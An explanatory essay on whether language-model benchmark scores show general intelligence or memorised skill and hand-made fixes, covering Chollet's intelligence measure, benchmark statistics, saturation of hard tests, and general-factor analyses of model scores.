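# Do language-model benchmark scores measure general intelligence, or narrow fixes made by human annotators?

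## What a benchmark score is and what is in dispute

A language model is a computer program that writes text piece by piece. It has learned from a very large body of text which piece is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers and researchers compare language models with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the score is usually the percentage of tasks a model gets right.

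In less than two years, the best models have gone from failing almost every question on some very hard benchmarks to answering most of them correctly. Researchers disagree about what this means, partly about the facts and partly about definitions. François Chollet, who devised the ARC puzzle tests, and others argue that high scores mostly reflect memorised skills and fixes for individual failures, which developers make using training data written by people. Others point out that scores on very different tests rise together, and infer that the models have a general capability. A third group accepts neither conclusion until someone shows that the test measures the ability it is meant to measure.

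### How developers make a language model

In the first stage, pre-training, engineers collect web pages, books and computer code, and software splits this text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A neural network, in effect a formula with billions of adjustable numbers, processes the tokens in order and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training software then adjusts the numbers to lower −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the actual next token, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Grammar, facts and methods of calculation help with prediction, so the network learns a good deal of each. It can also learn test questions that appear in the text. The presence of test questions, answers or close copies in a model's training data is called contamination.

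A network that has only been pre-trained continues documents and is not much use for answering questions. Post-training, meaning all training after that first pass, makes it better at answering them. Developers pay people, called annotators, to write, correct or rate examples. Some annotators write good answers to sample requests, and the network learns to imitate those answers. Others compare two answers from the model and mark the better one. Engineers use many of these comparisons to train a second network to predict which answer a person would prefer, then adjust the language model towards answers that the second network rates highly.

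More recently, developers have added reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. The model attempts a mathematics or programming problem many times, a program checks the final answer or runs the code, and the training software makes the successful attempts more likely. No annotator has to judge each attempt, although people still choose the tasks and set up the checks. Developers use this method to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

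Much of the dispute concerns post-training. A targeted fix is training data or rules added to repair one particular failure. For example, if users notice that a model miscounts the letters in a word, the developer might commission a few hundred worked examples of letter counting. Training on the test task means training on material of the same kind as a benchmark's questions without using the questions themselves. A developer does this by drilling a model on thousands of competition problems before testing it on a benchmark of competition problems. A student who works through past papers does the same, and few people would call it cheating. Developers are open about some of this training. On its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI attributes the model's ability at office work partly to "targeted training for professional environments". How such training affects the meaning of a score depends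 on how far the skill spreads beyond the practised tasks.

### From one question to a score

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI created it with nearly 1,000 outside experts. One question is about a small oval bone beside a tail muscle in hummingbirds. To answer it, a model must give the number of paired tendons that the bone supports.

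In *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the testers send the model each question with a fixed instruction to give an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. A second language model then receives the reply and the correct answer. It picks out the final answer from the reply and decides only whether it matches the correct one, allowing for rounding and for different ways of writing the same quantity. The score is the number of matches divided by the number of questions.

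Other benchmarks don't use a second model. GPQA Diamond consists of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A program compares the model's letter with the correct one (*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, 2026). All these benchmarks grade only the final answer, so a model gets full marks for a correct answer reached by bad reasoning and nothing for sound reasoning with a slip at the end. A model can therefore earn marks by using shortcuts, which are cues that give the right answer on the test but not on the wider class of problems the test stands for.

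Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposes treating a benchmark's questions as a sample from a much larger pool that its authors might have written. The score then estimates the model's success rate on the whole pool. For a success rate *p* and *n* independent questions, the score's standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the true rate should lie within about two standard errors of the score 95% of the time. For a model that gets half the questions right, the margin is 2 percentage points either way on the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, 7 points on GPQA Diamond, and 15 points on a test of 41 problems.

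The current Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, has 41 unpublished problems. With so few, a single problem can decide a record. When GPT-5 Pro took the Tier 4 record with 13%, it was one problem ahead of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a lead that Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes as not statistically significant. The usual formula for a confidence interval fails near the top of the scale. For 40 correct answers out of 41, it gives a range of 93% to 102%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against using it for benchmarks of fewer than a few hundred questions. The Wilson interval, which cannot exceed 100%, gives roughly 87% to 99.6%. Such formulas account only for chance in which questions are chosen, not for leaked questions or wrong answer keys.

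Chance also affects scores because the model picks its tokens partly at random, so it may fail a problem on one attempt and solve it on the next. Testers therefore have to say how many attempts they allowed. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without seeing its source code, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of tasks at the first attempt and 99.2% within four. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. If Sol had had the same chance of success on every task and every attempt, four attempts would have raised its score to about 96%. It gained only 13 points, so most of its first-attempt failures must have been on tasks that it failed repeatedly.

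A score also depends on the harness, the software around a model that sets its instructions, tools and memory during a test. OpenAI lists Claude Fable 5 at 63.8% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools such as web search. The testing firm Artificial Analysis lists it at 55.5% in *Humanity's Last Exam*, using a set-up where another model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered when Fable 5 declined to. Loosening a limit on length can also raise a score without any change in the model. In November 2025 Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens per FrontierMath problem because more and more models were running out, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

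### How fast scores have risen

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. Humanity's Last Exam was designed to postpone saturation as long as possible. It offered $500,000 in prizes and accepted only questions that the leading models of the day failed. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 accepted questions, and expert reviewers cut these down further. In early 2025, OpenAI's o1 had the best score on the full set, 8.0%. Because o1 was one of the models used to screen the questions, its low score makes later gains look slightly larger than they were. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores were partly by design.

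They also thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. But *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) reports that the best score in January 2026 was 38.3%, for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. By November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 74.2%, according to its product page (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2*). Fable 5.2 had tools and o1 did not, so their scores are not strictly comparable. The remaining gap to 100% may also be smaller than it looks, because experts who checked a sample of the public questions disagreed with the official answer in an estimated 15.4% of cases.

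Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose faster. Mathematics professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of its original 50 problems. Each spent some weeks on a small piece of research and turned the result into a question with a checkable answer. In July 2025 the best model, o4-mini, scored 6.3%, according to Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*. This was three of the 48 problems that Epoch AI had kept unpublished. Epoch AI suggested at the time that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. GPT-5.4 Pro later scored 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026 OpenAI reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, which corresponds to 40 of 41 problems. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated the same month. By then every problem had been solved by at least one model, according to henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6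 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, a report for the Chinese outlet QbitAI.

Part of the climb from 38% to 97.6% came from repairs to the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7 more, according to the change log in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Such errors can make a grader reject correct answers. In January, for example, Epoch AI found that its grader was rejecting correct solutions by GPT-5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.2 to one problem. Still, repairs to at most 19 problems cannot explain a rise from three solved problems to 40.

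Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* presents a harder test, made up of 68 questions in the tradition of the mathematician Paul Erdős that nobody had settled as of August 2026. Each answer requires a proof that a computer can check. GPT-6 Astra settled only two of the questions, on a budget of $300 per problem.

The models rank differently in the two histories. GPT-6 Astra was almost perfect on Tier 4 but got 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, 17 points behind Fable 5.2. Anyone who thinks scores reflect one general capability has to allow for differences this large.

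### Three claims about a score

News of a record tends to run together three claims that need different evidence.

The accuracy claim is that the model answers that share of the questions correctly under the stated conditions. Small samples, faulty answer keys and unreported extra attempts can make this claim unreliable. Careful testers can usually settle whether it is true, and Chollet and his opponents disagree little about it.

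The ability claim is that the model has the ability in the test's name, such as scientific reasoning. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Contamination and shortcuts can each make an accurate score poor evidence of the ability. To check a score, researchers can use a private set of test tasks withheld from the public and from model developers. They can also run a perturbation test, in which they change details of a problem that should not matter, or that change the answer, and compare the scores.

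The intelligence claim is that the model's abilities are general and extend to problems nobody prepared it for. Psychologists call the ability to solve such problems fluid intelligence and distinguish it from stored knowledge and skill. People who make this claim often cite a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for most of the variation in scores across many tests.

A person can accept one of these claims without accepting the next. Phan and colleagues write that a high score on their exam, Humanity's Last Exam, would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended questions but would not by itself suggest artificial general intelligence. Riemer and Peter doubt even the claim about ability. They argue that a bar exam predicts whether a person will make a competent lawyer because the understanding a person needs to pass it carries over to legal practice, whereas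 for a model the same exam measures only performance on the exam. They wrote this when the best score on Humanity's Last Exam was about half what it is now, but their argument never depended on low scores. Its weakness is that they assert that a model's exam performance doesn't carry over, without measuring whether it does. Their analogy is a good reason to ask for evidence from outside the exam, which could support or weaken their claim.

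Another difficulty with the intelligence claim is that people mean different things by general intelligence. OpenAI's charter defines a general system as a highly autonomous one that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Riemer and Peter describe artificial general intelligence as the capacity to perform any task at a human level or above. Chollet measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills it was not prepared for.

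The same machine can meet one of these definitions and fail the other. If a developer trained a model separately for every office job, and it did them all better than people do, it would meet OpenAI's standard. Chollet could still call the model unintelligent because of the amount of training each job took, and no benchmark score would show either OpenAI or Chollet to be wrong.

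## The case that scores show memorised skill and hand-made fixes

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) takes into account the training behind a score because he thinks a developer can produce high skill at almost any known task without producing intelligence. He says the developer can either build knowledge of the task into the system or give the system more practice. The score alone doesn't show how much of either the developer used, or how the system would handle an unexpected task.

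### Buying skill

In the 1970s, many researchers believed that a program would need nearly the whole range of human thought to play chess well, because people use planning, learning and judgement when they play. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but its makers found that neither the program nor what they had learned from building it was useful beyond similar board games. OpenAI's later system, OpenAI Five, gained its skill through practice, and beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after training on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. When the company let the public play against it, people who were not champions took only days to find reliable ways to win.

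Chollet's extreme example is a lookup table that stores situations from a game, each with a good move. In a new situation, it returns the move stored for the most similar old one. With enough entries, it could play any video game to any standard, but more entries for one game would never help it play another. In 2019 he thought the neural networks of the day were conceptually similar to such a table.

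Chollet thinks people are right to infer intelligence from a person's chess or exam results. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it using abilities that would also help with other tasks. The inference fails for a machine because its developer may have built in the skill without giving it those abilities. If an engineer studies a puzzle from an IQ test and writes a program that solves it, the intelligence at work is the engineer's. Chollet compares the program to the ink and paper of a written proof. An annotator who writes the right answer to a question that a model got wrong does much the same thing as the engineer. Chollet therefore wants tests of what he calls developer-aware generalisation, the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has met before.

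The argument shows that skill alone doesn't establish intelligence. A skilled system could still be intelligent, since one that worked out its own solutions could get the same score as the lookup table. To tell the two apart, a tester has to measure what went into each.

### The formula

Chollet does this with algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in a string of symbols *s* by the length of the shortest computer program that prints it, written *H*(*s*). A million zeros have a small *H*, because a short program can print them, while the record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has an *H* of about a million bits. *H*(*s* | *t*) is the length of the shortest program that prints *s* when given *t* as input.

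Let *S* be the shortest program that performs a task at a chosen level of skill. Priors, *P*, are the share of *S* that the system already has before it starts to practise:

*P* = [*H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | system at the start)] / *H*(*S*)

Experience, *E*, is the relevant new information that practice offers. At each step Chollet takes the amount that the step's data would tell a perfect learner about *S*, then adds up the steps:

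*E* = Σ [*H*(*S* | system now) − *H*(*S* | system now, new data)] / *H*(*S*)

Irrelevant data and repeats of what the system has already absorbed add nothing to *E*. A fact that a slow learner fails to absorb counts again the next time it comes up, so *E* can exceed 1.

Generalisation difficulty, *GD*, measures how far *S* differs from *F*, the simplest program that would have done as well as possible during practice:

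*GD* = *H*(*S* | *F*, system at the start) / *H*(*S*)

Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty (*GD*) with labelled points on a line. The point −0.75 is labelled False and 0.15 is labelled True. A short rule, "True if above zero", fits both, but it fails on the next point, −0.1, which is labelled True. A longer program that stores the old points and copies the label of the nearest one labels it correctly. If the simplest rule that fits the practice points also passes the test, *GD* is zero and solving the task earns no credit for intelligence.

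The intelligence of a system over a range of tasks is then

*I* = average over tasks of { *ω* · *θ* · Σ *p*(*C*) · *GD* / (*P* + *E*) }

Here *θ* is the required level of skill and *ω* is the value the person measuring places on reaching it. The sum runs over every course of practice *C* that brings the system to that level, and *p*(*C*) is the probability of each. A system that learns the task only some of the time therefore gets less credit.

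Suppose systems A and B learn the same card game and both end up winning 60% of their games, which is the required skill. The shortest program that plays this well is 1,000 bits long. Each system starts with 200 bits of relevant knowledge, such as how to compare two cards, so *P* is 0.2 for both. *GD* is 0.5 for both, and each is certain to reach the required skill. A learns quickly, and its practice contains 800 bits of relevant new information, so *E* is 0.8. B takes in little from each game, so the same facts keep counting as new and add up to 4,800 bits by the time it plays as well as A. Its *E* is therefore 4.8.

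A: 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5

B: 0.5 / (0.2 + 4.8) = 0.1

A benchmark of card games would rank A and B equal, but on Chollet's measure A is five times as intelligent as B at this task. A third system, whose programmer wrote 950 of the 1,000 bits into it, would score lower than either on that measure. Its priors are 0.95, and its *GD* can't exceed 0.05 because only 50 bits are left for it to find, so it can't score much more than 0.05 however well it learns.

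Nobody can work out these numbers for a real language model, because no program can compute *H* for every string and outsiders rarely know what is in the training data. For practical comparisons, Chollet recommends choosing systems that can learn the same tasks to the same level and start with similar priors, then seeing which needs less experience. A language model and a person don't start with similar priors. Under the formula, only relevant information counts against a system, so a model that has read most of the web is penalised for the passages that help with the task and hardly at all for the rest. Two people who accept the formula can therefore disagree about the same model if they disagree about whether its training data contained tasks very similar to the one being tested.

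Chollet wanted a definition of intelligence that researchers could work towards, and doesn't claim that his is the only true one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word.

### Feathers, doors and repairs

In August 2024 Chollet applied the argument to language models in a talk at AGI-24, a conference in Seattle. He recalled early 2023, when people took models' exam results as a sign that lawyers and programmers would soon lose their jobs. According to the transcript on Metacast, he objected that exam writers assume candidates haven't seen the questions and answers before. The assumption is reasonable for people but not for a system trained on much of the internet.

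He then gave examples of failures. For some months after ChatGPT came out, it would answer that ten kilos of steel and one kilo of feathers weigh the same. The well-known trick question compares one kilo of each, and it appears all over the internet with that answer. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and offers a switch. Switching wins two times out of three. Chollet said that when someone altered the problem so that this reasoning no longer applied, models still gave the standard answer. (If the doors were made of glass, for instance, the contestant should simply choose the car.)

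Errors like these are good evidence of recall, because the answer given would be correct for the famous version. If the system had compared the weights and made a mistake, there would be no particular reason for its answer to be that they are equal.

Developers had since fixed the models' answers to both puzzles, but Chollet did not count this as progress. He said they had merely "special cased" the puzzles, using annotators' ratings to fix those particular questions. In his account, developers keep making such fixes as users' queries fail, and each fix works only until somebody changes the names or the wording. He estimated, without giving a source, that 10,000 to 30,000 people were working full time on annotated data for language models. If he was right about the cycle, models could keep improving on known questions for years without getting any better at questions nobody had yet reported.

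Chollet offered no direct evidence of how developers had made these repairs. The correct answers could also have come from a better model, or from annotators' examples that taught the model to check the quantities in any trick question. Counting annotators can't settle the matter, because thousands of people writing varied examples might well teach a general habit. A better test would be to try new variations, such as a trick question about litres of oil and water. The error rate on these should fall after the repair if the model learned a general lesson, and stay about the same if developers fixed only the feathers question.

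Chollet predicted that for any query that works, there is an equivalent wording that a person would readily understand but that will break the model. He cited *Embers of Autoregression* as evidence of how sensitive models are to such changes. But no number of examples can show that every query has a breaking reworded version, or that some will always remain as developers make more repairs. To test this empirical claim, a researcher would have to generate rewordings by a fixed rule, try them before and after a repair, and count the failures.

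How often a model fails rewordings matters because Chollet's prediction could be true both of a model that fails half of them and of a much more reliable one that fails one in ten thousand. People fail some rewordings too. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know the ark was Noah's.

### Fetching a program and composing one

Chollet also told the AGI-24 audience that a model's performance depends only on how familiar a task is, not on how complex it is. He had explained the idea behind this two months earlier in a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. Patel read him a question from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics on which models already scored about 95%. The problem was to work out how many students in a class of 30 are not 11, 12 or 13 years old, given that one-tenth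 are 11, one-fifth are 12 and one-third are 13.

The answer is 30 − 6 − 10 − 3 = 11. Patel thought a model had to reason to get this. Chollet replied that it could have stored a template for such problems, which is to add up the fractions of a total and subtract the sum from the total. The model would then only have to recognise the template and put in the new numbers. He was willing to call this reasoning, but he distinguished it from what people do when they have no suitable template, which is to build a new program from pieces of old ones. He thought language models could retrieve stored programs but could hardly compose new ones. In the talk he likened skill to a road network, which connects a fixed set of places, and intelligence to a road-building company, which can connect new ones as needed.

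Chollet's main illustration was the Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a key of 3, A becomes D. He said that models could decode messages with keys like 3 and 5, which are common in online examples, but not with an arbitrary key. Someone who understands the method can use any key, because changing the number doesn't make the problem more complex. He told Patel that models failed at 9. In Metacast's transcript of the later talk, the failing key is 13, which is a strange choice because that version of the cipher, called ROT13, is also common online. If models failed at 13 but managed 3 and 5, that would count against the idea that familiarity alone determines which keys they can handle.

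Long multiplication is a difficult case for the same claim. Chollet listed it among the tasks that models do badly despite having seen millions of examples, and he attributed this to poor generalisation from a memorised program. But a particular longer multiplication is both less familiar and more complex, so the failures can't show which of the two is responsible.

Patel objected that people need drilling too, and that nobody says children who spend years on algebra exercises have merely memorised algebra. Chollet agreed with much of this. He said that what people learn in school is mostly memorisation, that human thought always mixes pattern matching with reasoning, and that nobody can compose a new program without a stock of stored pieces. He also accepted that larger models pick up more general patterns and that language models generalise to some degree. But he argued that adding more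 skills, however many, would never amount to the ability to master an arbitrary new one quickly, because there are infinitely many possible skills and the world keeps changing.

Patel also brought up Google's Gemini 1.5, which could translate into a language with fewer than 200 living speakers when given a dictionary and a grammar book. The language was not in its training data. Chollet assumed that the model was reusing a template from that data. He may have been right, since grammars of different languages have a lot in common. But he hadn't identified the template, and he could have given the same reply to any success. If a task counts as familiar whenever a model succeeds and as unfamiliar whenever it fails, no result can contradict the claim that models succeed only on familiar tasks. Testing that claim requires measuring how familiar a task is before seeing the score, for example by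 searching the training data for close matches.

### What would change Chollet's mind

Patel asked Chollet what would persuade him that language models were on the path to general intelligence. Chollet wanted to see a critical mass of cases in which a model adapted on the fly to a task that was truly novel relative to its training data. Patel then asked whether the field would be on track if a model scored 80% on ARC, Chollet's benchmark of small coloured-grid puzzles, in which each puzzle follows a different rule that the solver has to infer from a few examples. "Quite possibly, yes", Chollet said, provided that nobody had trained the model on material designed to anticipate the test. He worried that a developer could generate hundreds of millions of similar puzzles for training, enough to cover the hidden ones in the test.

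Chollet soon revised his view in response to reasoning models. At the end of 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 roughly matched human scores on the first version of ARC. In January 2025 Chollet wrote, in a post that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog, that a system able to pass this test has "non-zero fluid intelligence" and is no longer pure memorised skill. He added that passing shows little about how intelligent the system is. According to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he regards 2024 as the year AI research turned to test-time adaptation, methods that let a system change its own state while it works on a problem.

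This fits his older distinction quite well. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) suggest that a model's written reasoning can serve as a program in ordinary language, which the model drafts and corrects for each problem. If so, reasoning models compose programs at least some of the time, and Chollet's 2024 claim that models mostly fetch them no longer applies to the best systems.

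Chollet has not changed his mind about pre-training. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, the abstract of a workshop talk, Chollet (2025) holds that large-scale pre-training "has plateaued on true generalization". Many researchers had similar doubts at the time. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). A panel of 24 researchers worked on it, and 475 people answered an accompanying survey, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence. About 67% of the respondents were academics and 19% worked for companies.

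The survey supports Chollet less than it may seem to. The question was about where scaling would lead, and a respondent could doubt that it would lead to general intelligence but still believe that existing models had learned a good deal more than memorised answers. Respondents also answered when reasoning models were new, and may not have counted them among "current approaches".

By January 2026 Chollet and colleagues had described the limits more precisely. They wrote that AI could reliably automate a kind of task if the pre-training data contained enough knowledge of the field and the task provided feedback that a machine could check. They cited gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and a perfect result in a programming contest. In their view, human reasoning does not depend on stored knowledge in the same way.

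This is a considerable retreat from Chollet's account at AGI-24, in which people fixed one query at a time. In the later account, they assemble knowledge and automatic checkers for a whole field. This is expensive, but the model can then solve new problems in that field and even some slightly outside it, so developers are still buying skill but get far more of it for their money.

The evidence that models depend on the two conditions is also incomplete. Successes in mathematics and programming show what models can do where both conditions hold. To show that models depend on them, researchers would have to compare fields that lack one condition with fields that have both. They would also have to allow for how much effort developers had put into each field, because developers naturally start where answers are easiest to check.

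Models have far exceeded the score Chollet set in his conditions to Patel. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, lists several at 98.5% on the original puzzles by November 2026. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% or 99.9% on the newer interactive games, depending on the harness. It is harder to establish whether the models met his condition about training. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues reported signs that ARC material was well represented in the training data of Google's Gemini 3. They could not tell whether Google had put it there on purpose, or how much it had helped.

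## The case that scores track a general capability

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests had little in common. He proposed that a single ability, which he called *g* for general intelligence, contributed to performance on all the tests. Researchers have since found the same pattern in many cultures, and in dogs and orangutans.

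Language models that score well in one subject tend to score well in others, as people do, and the pattern is stronger in models. A model that beats another at algebra usually beats it at history and programming too. If developers mostly repair failures one at a time, we still need to explain why the repairs progress at similar rates across such different subjects.

### From a table of correlations to one dimension

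A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores move together. It is 1 when they rise together along an exact straight line, 0 when they have no straight-line relation, and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. People's scores on different mental tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average. The correlations below are for 591 language models and come from *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024).

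| | School maths (GSM8K) | Algebra and statistics | European history |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 1 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Algebra and statistics | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 |
| European history | 0.68 | 0.80 | 1 |

Principal component analysis reduces such a table to a few dimensions. The software first rescales each test so that its scores have an average of 0 and a variance, or spread, of 1. It then looks for the weighted sum of the tests that varies most from model to model, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. If *w* stands for a test's weight and *r* for a correlation, the variance of the sum is

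Σ *w*ᵢ *w*ⱼ *r*ᵢⱼ

over all the cells of the table. Here the best weights are 0.57, 0.60 and 0.57, which give a variance of 2.52. The three tests have a total variance of 3, so this first component accounts for 84% of it. With three unrelated tests it would account for a third.

Factor analysis assumes that each score is a loading times a common factor, plus a part specific to that test. If this is right, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.825, 0.970 and 0.825 reproduce the table above, and the average of their squares, 77%, is the common factor's share of the variance. Because the two methods give different percentages for the same data, only large differences between studies mean much.

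Either calculation will find a large first dimension in any table of strongly correlated test scores. That dimension summarises the scores but doesn't show that a single ability produced them.

### How strong the pattern is

In March 2024 Ilić and Gignac took the scores of 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a public repository. They removed near-duplicates, partly by comparing the models' names, which left 591. All the correlations among their 12 tests were positive, and the average was 0.73. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in studies of people. They found only one narrower factor, which combined reading and knowledge, although they had expected separate factors for reasoning, mathematics, reading and knowledge.

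The comparison with people somewhat overstates how much more strongly models' scores correlate. Models don't get tired, so they can take tests of hundreds or thousands of questions, and longer tests contain less noise to weaken the correlations. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The tests were also rather alike. Nine of the 12 came from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and none tested spatial ability. The verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test correlate at 0.55 to 0.60, so most of the gap disappears when both models and people are judged on short language tests. Ilić and Gignac also dropped questions that models with higher total scores weren't more likely to get right, which makes a test more consistent and can raise its correlations with others.

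Epoch AI found a similar result across a more varied set of 17 benchmarks. It used rank correlation, which compares only how two tests order the models. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for two benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds. (A note on the method swaps the last two figures, but the gap is small either way.) If scores mostly reflected separate preparation for each subject, we would expect benchmarks of different kinds to correlate much less than benchmarks of the same kind.

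Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed the largest recent sample, 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks, in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. They found a single factor that explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. They took this partly as a criticism of the benchmarks, since ten tests that measure the same thing are mostly redundant.

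They then gave ten models some tests adapted from neuropsychology. One was Raven's matrices, which psychologists regard as a standard measure of fluid intelligence. The test-taker works out the missing piece of a three-by-three grid of patterns. The models' scores on the picture version had almost no correlation (0.09) with their average on ordinary benchmarks, which counts against equating the common factor with fluid intelligence. But with only ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. The models were also much worse with pictures than with text on all the new tests, so the matrices may have measured how well the models read images. Haznitrama and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between the combined score on their tests and the benchmark average.

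### Later models, larger models

In a group of children aged five to fifteen, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated because older children are taller and know more words. Benchmark scores could be correlated across models for a similar reason. Epoch AI warns that models released far apart in time will rank the same way on almost any benchmark, and some of its data run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025.

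Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tested how much of the pattern is due to release dates. The data covered 39 models, of which 19 had scores on all five main benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, GPQA Diamond, MATH (competition mathematics problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). The first component accounted for 90% of the variance. Krakauer then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. All ten correlations between pairs of benchmarks stayed positive, but their average fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell to 77%.

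So release dates inflate the general factor but don't create it. Comparisons of models released within about a year of one another support this. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among seven from April to September 2024.

The "fall" in Krakauer's title is this drop from 92% to 77% in how much the tests have in common. The scores themselves kept rising. Krakauer attributes the drop to developers taking different paths, such as tuning models for code or building reasoning models. The share fell further, to 64%, on a set of four benchmarks after September 2024, but that figure comes from four models, too few for a significance test.

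The general share of the variance could also have fallen simply because the leading models converged and scores on the older benchmarks approached the maximum. Suppose that models' general level has a standard deviation of 20 points, and that each test adds unrelated variation with a standard deviation of 5. The general level then accounts for 400/425, or 94%, of the variance in each test. Among models that are closer together, with a standard deviation of 5 in general level, it accounts for only half, even though the models' abilities are no more specialised.

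Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the scores and found that most of the correlations between the remainders were negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer interprets this as a trade-off, in which being stronger in one area makes a model weaker in another. But the subtraction would produce negative correlations anyway. The five tests have almost equal weights in the component, so each model's remainders add up to roughly zero, and a positive remainder on one test requires a negative one elsewhere. For five tests with equally variable remainders, this forces an average correlation of −0.25. The positive correlations, between competition mathematics and graduate-level science and between school mathematics and programming, are more informative and suggest two families of skills. However, Krakauer's significance tests did not confirm a second dimension.

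Size raises a similar difficulty. Among the models Ilić and Gignac studied, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) correlated with the general factor at 0.54, and most of the gain came below about 10 billion parameters. If a larger network gets better at history and algebra without separate work on either, that is what people mean by a general capability, and subtracting the effect of size would remove that capability from the measurement. Subtracting the effect of release date would do the same if later models are better because of better general training. But the correlations would look the same if later models were better because developers bought more examples for every subject each year.

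### One number for each model

Epoch AI assumes that a single dimension is good enough and uses it to compare models that never took the same tests. Its Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

This is an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should get 50%, while much weaker models get close to 0% and much stronger ones close to 100%. On a multiple-choice test with four options, the curve starts from 25%, the score expected from guessing. Software finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best match the known scores. An early version covered about 200 models and 40 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's capability is 130 and GPT-5's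 is 150.

Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.15, *a*(*C* − *D*) for Astra is 0.15 × 6 = 0.9, so its expected score is 1/(1 + e^(−0.9)), or 71%. Fable 5.1 should get 65%, Sol 57% and GPT-5 18%. On an easier benchmark with a difficulty of 130 and the same slope, Astra and Sol should both get over 99%, so their scores would give almost no evidence of which is better. The index can still rank them by their results on harder tests, while the easy test helps place older models on the same scale.

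A two-point lead on the index is small. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for OpenAI's older model o3 is about three points wide. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so two points is about seven weeks of progress.

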